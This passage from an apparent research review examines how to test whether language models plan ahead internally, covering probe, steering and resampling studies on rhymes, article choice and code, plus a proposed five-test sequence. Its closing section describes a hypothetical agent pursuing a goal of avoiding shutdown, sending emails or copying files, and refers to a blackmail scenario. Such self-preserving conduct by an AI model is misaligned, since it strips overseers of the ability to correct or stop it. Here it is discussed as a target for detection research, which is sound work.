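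The evidence so far is moderately encouraging. Li and colleagues found that accuracy changed smoothly as they scaled their chosen neurons up or down, though averaging over many questions would hide sudden jumps on individual ones. Their method agreed with the ablation test only somewhat less for the model that wrote about 4,000 tokens per solution than for the one that wrote 550.

An average effect near zero is harder to interpret, because the feature may do nothing, or it may help in half of the rollouts and hurt in the other half. Researchers can check by grouping the rollouts according to the text before the intervention.

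### An order of work

These methods complement each other because the ones that take more compute need only a few targets, which the others can supply. The plan below would be reasonable for a trace of 4,200 tokens and 144 sentences, assuming the decisive step is near the middle and rollouts average 2,100 tokens.

| Step | Rollouts | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sample from 15 evenly spaced points to find where the outcome shifts | 15 × 40 | 1.3 million |
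| Sample from each of the 10 sentences around the largest shift | 10 × 100 | 2.1 million |
| Confirm the chosen sentence with new rollouts, with and without it | 2 × 200 | 0.8 million |
| Trace circuits at a few tokens in that sentence | none | none |
| Change 10 groups of features from the circuits and 10 equally active control groups, and compare with no change | 21 × 100 | 4.4 million |
| Run the four text-and-cache arms for the most influential group | 4 × 500 | 4.2 million |

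The total, including the tests of features, is about 13 million tokens, less than half of the 30 million needed to resample every sentence 100 times. Wei and colleagues' deletion scores could narrow the search further with little extra computation, but they may miss a planning sentence that acts mainly through later steps.

The plan can detect only large effects at first. With 40 rollouts per point, the difference between two points has a standard error of 0.11, so a shift of 10 percentage points would probably go unnoticed. With 100 rollouts for each group of features, the standard error is 0.07. Because the plan tests ten groups, the largest estimated effect will tend to be bigger than the true one. The final step gives a new estimate with a standard error of about 0.03.

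## Testing whether a model is planning

In latent planning, a model has an unstated internal representation of a later output, which causes that output and shapes the text leading up to it. An internal feature can influence an answer thousands of tokens later without being part of a plan. For example, a feature that makes the model write "Wait" may lead to a correct answer that the model had not represented in advance. Some researchers use weaker definitions, so the same behaviour can count as planning in one study and not in another.

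### What counts as a plan

The weakest definition of planning requires only that researchers can decode later text from the model's current activations. Pal and colleagues (2023) predicted upcoming tokens this way but did not call it planning. Dong and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations at the end of a prompt to predict what a model's story would contain, and they described this as planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give a counterexample to this definition. A model that is writing the even numbers in order only has to add two to the last number, yet a probe could predict many of its future tokens.

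They also repeated this kind of experiment, asking models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal. In Llama-3-8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7. They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In all the models they tested, the story switched to the other animal in fewer than 10% of cases and usually kept the original one. So the information the probe used at that token mostly did not determine the animal. But the model still had access to the rest of the prompt, so it may also have represented its choice at other positions.

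A stricter definition requires an intervention. For Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, a feature belongs to a plan for a later token if it meets two criteria:

- **Future-token encoding:** the feature's output direction promotes the later token, ranking it among the top few in the vocabulary.
- **Precursor influence:** subtracting that direction at an earlier position and regenerating the text changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output.

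Hanna and Ameisen also set two conditions for planning. In forward planning, a representation of a word or concept causes the model to write it later. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to write a context that suits it. Their example is "The capital of Texas is Austin". The model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and this may cause it to write "Austin" later. But "is" would fit any capital, so the model doesn't need to represent Austin to write "is", and the sentence probably involves no backward planning.

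Both definitions require the words in between to depend on the representation. Nainani and colleagues accept any change in those words, while Hanna and Ameisen require words that prepare for the target. The second requirement is harder to measure, but a model can meet the first without planning, because changing one token usually changes the tokens after it.

### Useful leftovers from earlier predictions

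Activations can help predict later tokens even if the model didn't compute them for that purpose. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why activations help with later tokens. Under pre-caching, the model computes features because they may help later, even though they don't help with the next token. Under breadcrumbs, the features that help most with the next token also happen to help later.

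Training can produce pre-caching because later positions read earlier activations through attention. The training signal, or gradient, therefore contains a term for every pair of positions:

```
gradient  =  sum over positions i ≤ j of
             effect of the computation at i on the error at j
```

The terms in which i comes before j train a forward pass to prepare for later predictions. Wu and colleagues removed these terms and kept only those with i = j. They call this myopic training because each forward pass learns only to predict its own next token. Later passes can still use what earlier passes computed.

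They first tried an artificial task designed to require preparation. The model reads a series of random numbers x and predicts an output y at each step:

```
y(n)  =  sin(10·x(n−1)) + ... + sin(10·x(n−10))    with probability p
y(n)  =  x(n)                                      otherwise
```

The input shows which rule applies. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a small network, so it helps to compute and store each one when its number arrives. With p = 0.3, an ordinary two-layer transformer had an error of 0.003, while a myopic one had an error of 1.03. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.26. The ordinary model learned to store the sines even with p = 0.01, when about 90% of them are never needed.

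On natural text, preparation mattered much less. A small GPT-2 model had a prediction loss of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training, while a version that could not use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier positions, although it was not trained to prepare for later ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of the effect in small models, but they found that pre-caching increased with size in the Pythia models, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters.

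*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the breadcrumbs explanation for Gemma 2. The more pre-caching had contributed to a feature's development, the less the feature contributed to predicting tokens up to five places ahead. The training task also affects how far ahead the information in a model's activations extends. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), the activations of models trained on an artificial grammar contained information mostly about the next few tokens, while those of models trained to find paths contained information about tokens much further ahead.

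Pre-caching differs from planning. A model can store a sine without representing any output that will use it. A plan can also help the model predict the next token. If a model is going to write "accountant", representing that word helps it choose "an" instead of "a", so even myopic training could reward this kind of planning.

### Choosing "a" or "an"

Hanna and Ameisen used this case to test five Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They gave the models 458 descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is", of which 353 called for "a" and 105 for "an". All five models usually wrote "a" when it was needed, but the two smallest never wrote "an". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models did progressively better on "an", and only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote it in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

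A missing answer does not fully explain why the smaller models failed. In a related task, the model had to complete a sentence about how many animals remained after some left. Small models could work out that one dog was left, but they did not use that number to choose the verb, and wrote "there are 1 dog".

Attribution graphs for the first task contained features for the planned word, such as "accountant", which activated features that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested these links by setting the planning features to zero where a model had answered correctly, and multiplying them by five where it had answered wrongly. Setting them to zero made "an" less likely where it was correct, and boosting them greatly improved the models' answers where they had wrongly written "a". Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", which the models are already biased towards. Boosting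 randomly chosen features did not help. The boosting result is particularly convincing because disrupting a model at random rarely corrects its mistakes.

A feature for "accountant" might promote "an" merely because its output direction resembles the one for "an". To test this, the interventions were repeated with all the other features frozen, which left only the direct effect. The effects became much weaker, and boosting now did harm as often as good, so most of the influence passes through intermediate features that select the article. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but this explanation is less plausible for "is 1" in the dog sentence, where similar interventions also worked.

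The planned word comes immediately after the article, so this is planning over the shortest possible distance. Planning also varied with the task. The models had few planning features when choosing between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", and changing those features had little effect. Chinese nouns need particular measure words, much as English uses "loaf" for bread. Swapping the planning features between sentences produced the expected measure word about 20% of the time in the smallest model and 52% in the largest, although this test used only ten sentences.

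### Plans and side effects in code

Nainani and colleagues tested whether Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, plans over longer distances when it writes short Python programs. They chose 60 tasks that the instruction-tuned version had solved. Their method classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised. In the improvised cases, features for the later token mattered only immediately before the model wrote it. The method could not clearly classify the rest, for reasons such as interventions that turned the output into nonsense and target tokens that already appeared in the prompt.

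In one case of planning, the model was writing a program that had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature that promotes "1" was active several tokens before the model wrote "1". When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma that introduces the sorting rule, and it never wrote the "1".

This meets both criteria, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The program has no place for the "1" after the bracket closes, so anything that turned the comma into a bracket would also have removed the "1". A stricter test would suppress the feature, insert the comma anyway, and check whether the "1" returns. If it does, the feature affected the "1" only by producing the comma.

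In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) ran a similar control on Gemma3 27B. They asked how many keys were left after someone lost four of seven, and started the answer with "Now there". Then they steered the model towards the answer "1" by adding a vector to its activations at the question mark. The model wrote "is" in 93% of runs and "1" in 58%. When the researchers wrote "is" into the text without steering, the model never answered "1". The steering must therefore have affected the number through the cache and not only by changing the verb. This question was one of the most responsive to steering. Across the test set, steering changed the number in at most 9% of cases.

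Nainani and colleagues also compared the instruction-tuned model with its base version. The base model solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, the base model had features for both the correct formula and a wrong one, and when the researchers suppressed the features for the wrong one, it wrote the correct formula. This suggests that instruction tuning improved the choice between existing plans, though 13 tasks are too few to establish a general pattern.

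### Rhymes in open-weight models

The couplet study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found features for candidate rhymes at the line break, several words before the rhyme. The same test on other models has given mixed results. When Nainani and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B the same first line, it ended its reply with "habit". They concluded that the model had improvised, because the features for that word affected the output only at the last step.

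Hanna and Ameisen found a similar mechanism in Qwen-3. As the second line nears its end, features that detect this make the model attend back to the end of the first line, where it picks up the sound it has to match. When the researchers suppressed the rhyme features there and boosted those for another sound, the two largest models used the new rhyme about 40% of the time. They normally rhymed about 60% of the time, so this is substantial evidence of forward planning.

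The evidence for backward planning was weak. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from second lines written with and without steering, then had the steered model complete them. It produced the new rhyme equally often from both, so the steered wording did not suit that rhyme noticeably better than the original wording. They did find some short-range preparation, such as features for "night" that were active before the phrase "in the night". When they steered the models with such features in ordinary stories, at most 10% of the outputs made sense, contained the target word and adapted the preceding words to suit it.

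Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes on models of up to 70 billion parameters to predict the last word of the second line, about eight tokens after the line break. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, probes at the line break did much better than probes at the first word of the new line. Probes predicting eight tokens ahead in ordinary text did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

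They then tested whether the models used this information. They gave a model two versions of a first line that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and replaced the line-break activations in one run with those from the other. In Gemma-3-27B, doing this at layer 33 made the second line rhyme with the other word in 63% of runs (95% interval: 48% to 78%). In every other model the effect was close to zero, although replacing the activations on the rhyme word itself changed the rhyme in most of them.

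Ma and Rui traced the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which copy information from the rhyme word to the line break. Transferring only the information these heads copied from the other rhyme word changed the rhyme in 57% of runs, about 90% of the full effect. The same procedure with randomly chosen heads had no effect. The study used only five pairs of prompts, and the success rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% across them. It also measured only the final rhyme, so it doesn't show whether the earlier words led up to it.

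*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) had four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters write the last line of four-line poems, and found no plan at the line break before that line. Replacing all the activations at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Another test shows that a strong intervention can change the wrong part of the output. When Jacopin boosted features for a different rhyme word at the line break, the model started the last line with that word in 703 of 720 samples, leaving the rhyme at the end unchanged.

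Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found more planning. To steer a model, they averaged the activations for first lines ending in one sound, subtracted the average for another sound, and added 1.5 times the difference to the activations at a single token. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all the models. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The Gemma3 27B result agrees with Ma and Rui's.

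Researchers measured backward planning by removing the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then having the model supply a new last word. If the model had chosen the rest of the second line to lead to the rhyme, those words alone should often be enough for it to produce the rhyme again. Every model produced the rhyme more often than chance. When the second line had been written under steering toward a different rhyme, the models produced that new rhyme about as often as they produced the original rhyme from ordinary lines.

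Hanna and Ameisen's test measures something different, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict theirs. They left the first line in place and kept steering, so the model could work out the rhyme at the last word regardless of the earlier words in the second line. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the words in the second line could supply the rhyme. Their test is better at detecting whether the model prepared for the rhyme, but it doesn't show how early the model began. Even if the model chose "light" only after writing "bathed in a golden", those words would still lead it to "light" with the first line removed.

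### Five tests on one couplet

Each of these experiments on its own leaves an important alternative explanation open. A sequence of five tests would rule out most of these alternatives. Researchers have run several of the tests, or close versions of them, but the full sequence is a proposal.

In one of Maar and colleagues' couplets, the first line is "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", and Gemma2 9B continues "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The possible plan is a representation of the "-ick" sound at the line break. The numbers below are invented, and each rate is out of 200 generated lines.

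1. **Is the target decodable?** Train a probe on other couplets to predict the final rhyme from the activations at the line break. Suppose it predicts "-ick". This is weak evidence, because the network could have copied the sound from "brick" without using the copy.

2. **Does the representation cause the target?** Steer from "-ick" to "-ain" at the line break only, and let the model write the second line. Suppose the share of lines ending in "-ain" rises from 1% to 60%, while a random vector of the same size leaves it at 1%. The representation then influences the rhyme.

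3. **Does it shape the words in between?** Remove the first line and the last word, as Maar and colleagues did, and have the unsteered model complete what remains. Suppose 20% of the steered lines now end in "-ain", compared with 3% of the ordinary ones. Repeat this after removing the last three or four words, to find out how early the preparation began.

4. **Does its influence survive when those words change?** Keep the steered cache at the line break, but replace the start of the second line with words from an unsteered run, recompute their cached values without steering, and regenerate the rest. If half of the lines still end in "-ain", the representation can redirect a line that began differently. If the share falls to 2%, the steered wording had carried the effect.

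5. **Is it more than re-reading the cue?** Without steering, stop the second line from attending to "brick" but let it attend to the line break. If most lines still rhyme with "brick", the line break contains enough to guide the rhyme. If few do, the model normally looks back at the word itself.

| Results | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Passes test 1 only | The information is present, but the model may not use it |
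| Passes 1 and 2, fails 3 | The representation sets the rhyme, but the rest of the line doesn't prepare for it |
| Passes 1 to 3, fails 4 | The representation influences the wording early on, and the wording then leads to the rhyme |
| Passes 1 to 4, fails 5 | The model can follow a plan that researchers insert, but normally re-reads the cue |
| Passes all five | The model has a latent plan for the rhyme sound |

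By this standard, the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B passes only the first test. Gemma-3-27B is the strongest case among the open-weight models. It passes the first two tests, and Maar and colleagues' results are evidence that it passes the third. They also found that Gemma still rhymed well when they blocked attention to either the last word or the line break, but not when they blocked both. This is evidence that it passes the fifth test. It also shows that the model has two copies of the information, so blocking one copy may not affect the rhyme even if the model normally uses that copy. The fourth test has not been done.

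Passing all five tests would not show that the model had planned a particular word. Steering between the words "light" and "night" changed their frequency by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. Steering between rhyme sounds could have a larger effect. The features in Claude 3.5 Haiku stood for particular words, so that study is stronger evidence that the model planned a particular word. Results from one couplet are also weak evidence about others, so researchers would need to repeat the tests on many first lines and report how much the results vary.

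### What regenerated text adds to a circuit trace

A circuit trace can find features for "trick" at the line break but can't show when the model becomes committed to that word. The activations at the line break depend only on the text so far, so they are identical in a run that will end in "trick" and one that will end in "stick". If both endings are possible, the choice between them must come later, from the sampled words. Regenerating the line from several points would show when. With invented numbers:

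| Text so far | Any "-ick" rhyme | "trick" |
|---|---|---|
| First line and line break | 90% | 40% |
| ... "And stood for years," | 91% | 42% |
| ... "enduring every" | 95% | 93% |

Here the first line determines the rhyming sound, but "trick" doesn't become nearly certain until just before the model writes it. A "trick" feature at the line break would represent one of several candidate words rather than a decision.

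Regeneration can also show whether the model keeps or revises a plan. Researchers could start the second line with "And stood for years against the driving", which makes "rain" a likely next word. If the model still ends the line with an "-ick" rhyme, its plan has survived the change of wording, whereas writing "rain" would mean it has dropped the rhyme. For a fair test, they should choose openings that the model sometimes writes itself. Probes at each later word could then show whether the old target word fades as a new one appears.

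The crossed design described earlier can also show whether a plan acts through the text or the cache, which a single trace can't. In the couplet, most of the effect might come from the steered wording, so anyone reading the line could see the preparation. If most of it comes from the cache, readers may see little of that preparation before the last word.

Text-based methods can't identify the plan's content, though. If 90% of regenerated lines rhyme with "brick", the model might represent the sound, a list of possible words or an instruction to look back at the first line. Reaching the same ending from different openings also isn't enough to show a plan. A model solving an arithmetic problem will reach 7 from many openings if 7 is the right answer, because the problem determines the result. The counting-sequence objection therefore applies to the model's behaviour as well as its activations.

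Identifying the content and mechanism of a plan requires measurements inside the forward pass. Hanna and Ameisen found which features represented "accountant" and which ones then led the model to write "an". Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in Gemma2 9B that attend to the end of the first line and help choose words in the middle of the second. In four couplets, changing only the output of these heads reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering. Regeneration can show which words are worth tracing, but it would not have revealed either mechanism.

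### Written plans and long-term goals

A reasoning model often writes its plan down. Maar and colleagues call such a plan explicit, and call a plan implicit if it exists only in the activations. Researchers can test an explicit plan by resampling the sentence that states it, and such sentences tend to have large effects. But this test measures only what the sentence contributes. A model might write a plan that it doesn't follow, or follow a written plan while representing a further aim that it never states.

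Most experiments on hidden plans have looked at a single word or sound, a few tokens ahead. Pursuing a goal over a long task is a different ability. An agent trying to avoid shutdown, for example, might send an email, copy a file or do nothing for an hour, depending on what it finds. It has no single target token, and it has to keep its goal while its immediate actions change. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing a circuit back from a direction in the activations that represents a type of action, such as refusing a request. They note that researchers have rarely done this.

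The five tests could be adapted to such a goal, with a category of actions as the target. Researchers would need to decode the goal, change it at one step, and see whether the final action and the steps before it change. They would then regenerate the task with new obstacles to see whether the agent finds another way to achieve the same goal. The last test would be the hardest, because an agent's instructions and situation usually remain in its context. In the blackmail scenario described earlier, for example, the agent could respond to the shutdown emails afresh at every step without carrying a goal forward. To rule this out, researchers would have to remove or block the emails partway through and check whether the agent continued to act on them. The agent could also recover the goal from its own earlier notes, so researchers would have to replace those with notes that don't mention it.

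A negative result for a small model is weak evidence that larger models don't plan. The open-weight models in these studies have at most 70 billion parameters and are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, and planning increased with size in several of the tests. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that training on human text creates little pressure to plan, because the text supplies the correct next word even after the model has predicted a wrong one. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output may create more, since the model then has to continue from its own mistakes. Running the same five tests on a model before and after such training would show whether it does.
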